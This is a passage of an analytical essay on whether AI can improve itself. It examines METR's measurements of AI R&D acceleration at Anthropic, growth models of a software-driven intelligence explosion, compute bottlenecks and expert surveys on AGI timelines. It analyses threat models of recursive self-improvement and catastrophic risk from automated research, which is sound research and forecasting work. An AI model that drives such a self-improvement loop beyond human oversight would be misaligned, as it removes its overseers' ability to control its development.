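| Retrieving them accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends on adding the scores. Multiplying them, which might make sense if a mind needs all ten abilities to work together, would give both models zero because neither can store long-term memories. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5.

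Bundy's third forecast fits this table well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 most weaknesses shrank, three abilities didn't improve at all, and only the weaknesses in mathematics and in reading and writing disappeared entirely. But the forecast was very safe, because it would fail only if AI became competent at everything, and people aren't competent at everything either. A machine could outperform every human scientist and still be incompetent in some areas, so the forecast is compatible with superintelligence in most of the fields that matter.

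### General but uneven, or a good imitation?

The models may have general abilities that are stronger in some areas than in others, which would explain these results. The management professor Mollick (2026) takes this view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He says its weak spots are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

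The other explanation is that the models were trained on so much data that almost nothing people ask of them is new. Their apparent general intelligence would then be an enormous collection of narrow skills, and they should do much worse on tasks that don't closely resemble anything in their training data. If the models really are general, their failures should depend more on which abilities a task requires than on how unfamiliar it is.

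There used to be strong evidence of imitation. In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a likely English sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same for both. They later found the same tendency in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did much better overall.

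The 2026 results are harder to explain as imitation. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so there was no proof to copy. Even if the proof combines techniques from the existing literature, human mathematicians work that way too. If imitation can solve a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years, then the fact that AI systems imitate is little reason to expect them to be limited. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the same conclusion, though the systems may have practiced on similar games.

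Learning on the job is a clearer weakness. An employee learns how an office works after a month there, but a language model mostly stops learning when it is released, as Sutton complained. Developers get around this by letting it keep notes, search old files or work with very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide the missing ability, but ARC Prize's results suggest that they can work very well over short periods. Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even with its reasoning turned off, when the software preserved its working state between moves, which means that memory was much of what it lacked in the standard set-up.

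Most office work, however, lacks the clear rules of these games. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a chart crowded with far too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. They found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples and at tasks that need judgement. A model that can work out an unknown game faster than most people apparently can't always identify what a set of good charts has in common. This fits uneven general ability better than imitation, since charts are far more common in training data than the games are.

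Physical work is hard to judge from this evidence, because Mollick's definition leaves it out, Hendrycks and colleagues test only cognitive abilities, and ARC-AGI takes place on a screen. Google DeepMind gave an early indication in 2023 with RT-2, a robot controller trained first on text and images from the web and then on recordings of robot arms. In situations that the recordings didn't cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier controller without the web training. Knowledge from the web evidently helped it recognise objects and understand requests that were new to it. But it didn't learn any new movements from the web, and could only apply the ones in the recordings to new situations.

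## Can AI improve AI, and would limited computing power stop it?

Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2017 that none of the systems behind AI's recent advances improved itself in the way Good had imagined. That is no longer quite true. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. The system thus helped to build its successor, though a 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion.

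People use "AI improving AI" to mean three different things. The first is that AI writes code a researcher has asked for. The second is that AI leads research, including choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. The third is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems sustain a loop of accelerating progress even if nobody adds chips or people. The evidence is strong for writing code and mixed for leading research. The only evidence on the self-sustaining loop comes from growth models fitted to rather thin data.

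### Writing code and leading research

AI wrote over 80% of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The company reported in its October securities filing that the share was above 90% in September.

Research speeds up much less than coding does. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI did all the coding instantly, she would work twice as fast, and better coding tools couldn't speed her up any further. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues in a personal post that a large rise in code output need not mean an equal rise in research. When code is easier to produce, people can test ideas they would otherwise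 have skipped, but those ideas are presumably worse on average.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research its models lead. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

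Even if the 26% figure is right, people still led about three-quarters of the work. Removing 26% of a job speeds up the whole job by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or about 35%. Removing 90% allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and removing 99% a hundredfold one, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

METR tests models from the outside by measuring their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first establish how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty.

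With a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

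Long horizons are hard to measure because few experts will spend a week on a test task. For the version of the test it released in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the other 26. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes.

The models did much worse when the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is much closer to a lead researcher's work than fixing a program is, so the test-design result may be more informative about an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues add that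 GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve. But they also cite cases where AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and sometimes predicted more accurately which research ideas would work.

### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

None of this shows directly whether AI is speeding up AI progress. METR tried to find out by sending a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

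They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the year and a half before. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

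According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is now about 1.9 times the old one. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one without AI, and AI's help multiplied that by about 1.6. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

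Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. However, METR does not accept the company's figures uncritically. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging what the survey asked about. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

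METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning of automated research.

METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be close. But Anthropic's spending on computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so METR observed AI assistance combined with a growing supply of chips. It didn't observe what would happen if the supply stopped growing, which is the case that matters for a software-driven explosion.

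### When does each doubling come sooner?

Suppose AI systems do all the AI research, the number of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of the algorithms' efficiency takes ten months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. But the researchers have already found the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. If it takes 1.6 times as much work, twice as many researchers will finish it in eight months. If it takes 2.5 times as much, they will need twelve and a half months.

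| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.8 times | 34 months | 45 months |
| 2 times | The same | 50 months | 100 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 82 months | 333 months |

In the top row, the times add up to less than 50 months no matter how many doublings are included, though real systems would hit some limit before then. In the bottom row, the loop still becomes very slow, even though it runs entirely without people.

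Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* relies heavily on such diminishing returns to research. The standard example is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But chips went through about 21 doublings in those years, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. In the example above, the loop slows down only if each doubling takes at least 100% more.

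Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. The chip figures also overstate the case for an explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of research counts spending on equipment as well as people, and that extra AI researchers alone would achieve less. Returns may also diminish faster or slower in AI research than in chip research.

Their own model of the loop is:

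dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ is the effect of adding researchers. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which they write as r = λ/β > 1. In the table above, λ is 1, so r is about 1.5 in the top row and 0.76 in the bottom row.

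They rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

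That timetable is sensitive to its assumptions. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most growth models assume the pace would less than double. The speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that the historical estimates of r may be too high, because computing power was growing at the same time and may have caused part of the progress. The estimates could also be too low, since most leave out progress made after pretraining.

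The technology writer Ramez Naam, by contrast, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but no sudden leap, and he adds that he could easily be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips, and progress showed no sign of accelerating.

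METR's study of Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, counts against the last of these, though only weakly if the right figure is 1.4. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit has cost more than the last. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

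The cause of a five- to tenfold shortfall determines how worrying it is. If the loop is weak because people still do most of the work, it could strengthen quickly, because AI's share of research has been rising fast. But full automation won't fix a loop that is weak because ideas are getting harder to find.

### Chips for experiments

A newer sceptical argument is based on the chips that researchers, human or AI, need to test their ideas. The loop described so far includes only the chips needed to run the AI researchers.

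Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That implies a workforce of 20 million, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million without adding chips, each would have a ten-thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and many would have to wait to run theirs.

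Whitfill and Wu built this problem into a growth model:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L = H + A × I/c

- A is the quality of a company's algorithms.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- φ shows whether proportional improvements get harder to find (below 1) or easier (above 1) as algorithms improve. It equals 1 − β in the previous model.
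- F is the effective research effort, which combines chips and labour.
- λ is again the effect of more research effort, and they assume it is at most 1.
- K is research compute, the computing power available for experiments.
- L is the total research labour, from people and AI together.
- γ is the weight of chips relative to labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace chips.
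- H is human labour.
- I is inference compute, the computing power available for running AI systems.
- c is the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, so A × I/c is the number of them.

When σ is 1, F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows if a company adds researchers but no chips, with γ at one half.

| Researchers | Chips hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | In between (σ = 1) | Chips easy to replace (σ = 2) |
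|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is above 1, limited computing power is no obstacle in the long run, because researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing experiments that need less computing power and choosing them more carefully. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same as λ > β.

If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Extra researchers still help, but only with the share of research that depends on labour. The accelerating loop in the earlier example has a β of about 0.68. If γ is one half, labour contributes only 0.5, which is less than β, so that loop would slow down.

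If σ is below 1, no number of AI researchers can raise research effort above a ceiling, which is 2 in the table. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require φ > 1, meaning improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion.

They estimated σ from how companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. In their model, doubling the ratio of wages to chip prices raises computing power per employee by a factor of 2^σ. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A doubling of the price ratio went with about six times as much computing power per employee, so chips and labour look like good substitutes.

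They then tried a different assumption. Perhaps what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms don't raise x, because they help the experiments and the final training run equally. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

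The two estimates imply opposite answers from the same 27 observations, and neither is very solid. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments therefore hardly varies in their data, except by assumption, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong.

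The first estimate is less robust than they suggest. When they calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but in their own model an explosion is plausible only if σ is above 1. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so values below 1 are well within the margin of error.

A ceiling can also be very high. With σ at 0.89 and γ at one half, research effort could grow about 300-fold before levelling off, though even a tenfold increase would take more than 200 times as many researchers. Growth that levels off is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a tenfold rise in a company's research effort within a year would look rather like one in practice.

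How much researchers can learn from small experiments therefore matters most. Small experiments can understate the value of an idea. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, was modest at small scales and enormous at large ones. But researchers have also used scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. If AI researchers steadily got better at extrapolating, x would rise and the bottleneck would ease.

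### Better workers and more of them

Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and looks at a different constraint. The models above treat a large number of mediocre researchers as equivalent to a brilliant one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which he calls capability, from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. With chips and human staff fixed, a software-driven explosion requires both of these:

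- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ is the effect of more research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. In his model, σ, which he sets at 0.61, measures how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

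Whether progress accelerates depends on the slower of two improvements, in AI's efficiency and in its capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. Capability gains alone spread the same number of AI workers over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing growth rates. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and dividing the logarithms of these figures gives returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. He finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which gives returns of 3.45. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He chose the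 input ranges to cover the published estimates, so he stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency figure is close enough to 1 that the choice of source determines whether it is above or below 1. The returns would be 0.52 with Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year, which comes from small pretraining experiments, and 2.7 with Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

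The capability estimate is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI and it uses tasks from METR's software-heavy test. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless suggest that some research tasks are hard for a different reason. If people still have to do those tasks while time horizons keep doubling, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

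### How short can a generation be?

The philosopher Toby Ord derives a further condition from the "generation time", his term for how long one round of AI improving AI takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he notes that many growth models treat improvement as continuous, as though a slightly better AI could use its improvement at once. In reality, people or AI systems first have to design, train and test the next system.

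Ord proves that ability can shoot up towards infinity at a definite date only if two conditions hold. Ability must have no upper limit, and generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets the second condition, because each generation takes half as long as the last. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), generations still keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no such date, however much each generation improves on the last.

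Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

With a minimum generation time, Ord considers a different course plausible. Growth is first exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, then settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. He doesn't fit this theory to any data. Growth could still be fast enough to seem explosive to people living through it. If every generation took three months and were twice as capable as the last, ability would grow 16-fold a year.

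Ord also cautions that a measure can go to infinity without the machine becoming infinitely intelligent. An infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR tests. The model could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

### Patel's replies

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In passages that Smith quotes, he says both kinds of work depend on persistence and on connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both have checkable results. He doesn't think current models are good at most jobs, but he argues that getting good at one narrow job, AI research, would produce systems that are good at the others.

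*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers critics of that argument. Cindy Wu had objected on X that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure of progress that a system can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as a model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

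Prediction error is a weaker measure than he makes it sound, as GPT-4o and o3 showed. A combination of measures would be harder to game. But METR's results give Wu's objection some support, because models failed to design a useful test of AI in November. Patel could answer that people only need to supply the tests once, which may be true for a while. Tests stop being useful over time, though, as the repeated replacement of ARC-AGI shows.

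Another objection is that if better training data drives much of the progress, AI might need experts from every field to keep supplying it. Patel answers with his own study of pretraining, in which the gains came mainly from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without knowing much about law or medicine, so AI systems could presumably do it too. This is a good reply for pretraining, but it is less convincing for professional skills, where much of the recent improvement has come from practice tasks that experts helped to build.

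These replies are mostly about whether AI can do the research. Naam and Thorstad could accept all of them and still say that each discovery will take more effort than the last. The comparison with mathematics is also weakest on the point that Whitfill and Wu raise. Checking a proof takes very little computing power. Patel is right that one can also verify the results of AI research, but checking whether a new training method works at full scale means training a large model, which takes a lot of chips.

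### Not sufficient, but perhaps necessary

In 2017 the sceptics argued that AI needed new ideas as well as computing power. The newer argument is that AI can't test or use new ideas without enough computing power. Both claims can be true. The first counts against the hardware argument for an intelligence explosion, and the second counts against an explosion produced by Good's loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

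These arguments are also harder to reconcile than they might appear. If AI research will stall without more chips, then chips have been extremely productive. Further growth in computing power would therefore be very valuable, and a sceptic has to explain why companies won't keep paying for it.

Neither argument rules out rapid progress when ideas and computing power grow together, as they have since 2017. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the supply of chips will soon limit AI researchers, and progress will go roughly as fast as companies can pay for data centres and manufacturers can fill them. AI could speed that up by designing better chips, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. AI would therefore improve itself much more slowly through new chips than through software alone.

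## Do AI researchers share the sceptics' view?

Dubhashi and Lappin supported their 2017 claim that the singularity had a tiny probability by calling it "the view of most researchers at the forefront of AI research", but they cited no survey. Naam had drawn up a list of doubters, and the blogger Scott Alexander had answered it in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of senior researchers who took a near-term singularity or extreme risk from AI seriously. Since both sides had eminent names, a list of them couldn't have settled the matter. But by February 2017 three teams had asked researchers directly for their views.

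### The surveys of the time

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute that Paul Allen had founded, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a rank for distinguished researchers. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and released the results in May 2017.

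| Survey | Replies | What had to arrive | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | A machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 | The same | 50% chance by 2050 |
| Etzioni | 80 of 193 (41%) | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | In more than 25 years |
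| Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2061 |

Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, considered the last sample a fairly good cross-section of the field, whereas Müller and Bostrom had drawn many of their respondents from futurist conferences.

None of the respondents to Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence in the next 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. He combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Within weeks, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk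 of Artificial Intelligence". They objected that Etzioni had asked about dates but drawn a conclusion about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

Grouped differently, the answers to Etzioni's poll show that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Fellows who expected it in 2045 or in 2400 had to choose the same answer, so his poll doesn't really conflict with the other two.

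Dubhashi and Lappin's account of their colleagues' opinion is fair for the decade after 2016, but not for longer periods. Grace's respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people within nine years, and a median 10% chance that such machines would become vastly better than people within two years after that. Multiplying the two gives about 1% by 2027. Multiplying medians is crude, but the chance is clearly small. The most-cited researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a median 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it, which together give very roughly a one in four chance of superintelligence by 2080.

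Grace and colleagues also asked almost directly about an intelligence explosion. They described the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About half of the respondents gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Most researchers thought an explosion wasn't close, but they hadn't dismissed the argument that one could happen.

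### Two questions, seventy years apart

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are comparable.

| Year of survey | Replies | 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
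| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date barely moved in six years, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that it then moved 13 years closer in one year. ChatGPT was released during that year, between the two surveys. AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024 and titled its results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

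The gap between the last two columns is more troubling than the changes down each column. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better can do every occupation better. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them, yet the answers in 2023 were 69 years apart. People can therefore choose a column to support the claim that experts expect human-level AI within a generation or that they think it is a century away.

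The combined forecast also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent supplies only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each respondent's points and combine the curves, and both steps take judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Questions about danger are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and half of the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing. A University College London team instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and titled its article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.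 Both results may be accurate, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about something else.

### Would scaling be enough?

In March 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published the survey result most relevant to the 2017 dispute. Of the panel's 475 survey respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

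On that question, most of the field agreed with the sceptics eight years later. But the question was only about whether scaling is sufficient. A researcher who expects another idea as useful as the transformer in 2028 would answer "unlikely", and so would one who expects no such idea for a century. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were new, and one respondent might have treated reinforcement learning on top of a language model as more scaling while another treated it as the missing idea.

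Dubhashi and Lappin may also not have meant academics by "the forefront". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews and limited computing power in 11.

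The team invited 182 people, many of them chosen because they had worked on the subject, and interviewed the 14% who agreed, so the interviewees were not typical researchers. Their explanations of the split are more useful than the counts. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical interviewees added that companies have investors to impress. Each group had decent reasons to distrust the other's judgement.

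By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, had signed a public statement on the subject. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement isn't evidence of what people who didn't sign it think, but it makes it very hard to keep claiming that researchers at the forefront consider the prospect remote.

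### Opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

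Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. A newspaper headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition.

The institute has itself had trouble with this kind of wording. In an earlier round, it asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), among others, repeated it. The correction appears in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ because people in 2030 will be able to see what happened. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect that either nearly all the panel will report it or nearly none will, and guess a share near zero because the second is more likely.

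In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This preference isn't a forecast, but few people would want to stop work they expected to make little progress.

### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

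| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
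| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 4% | 5.7% |

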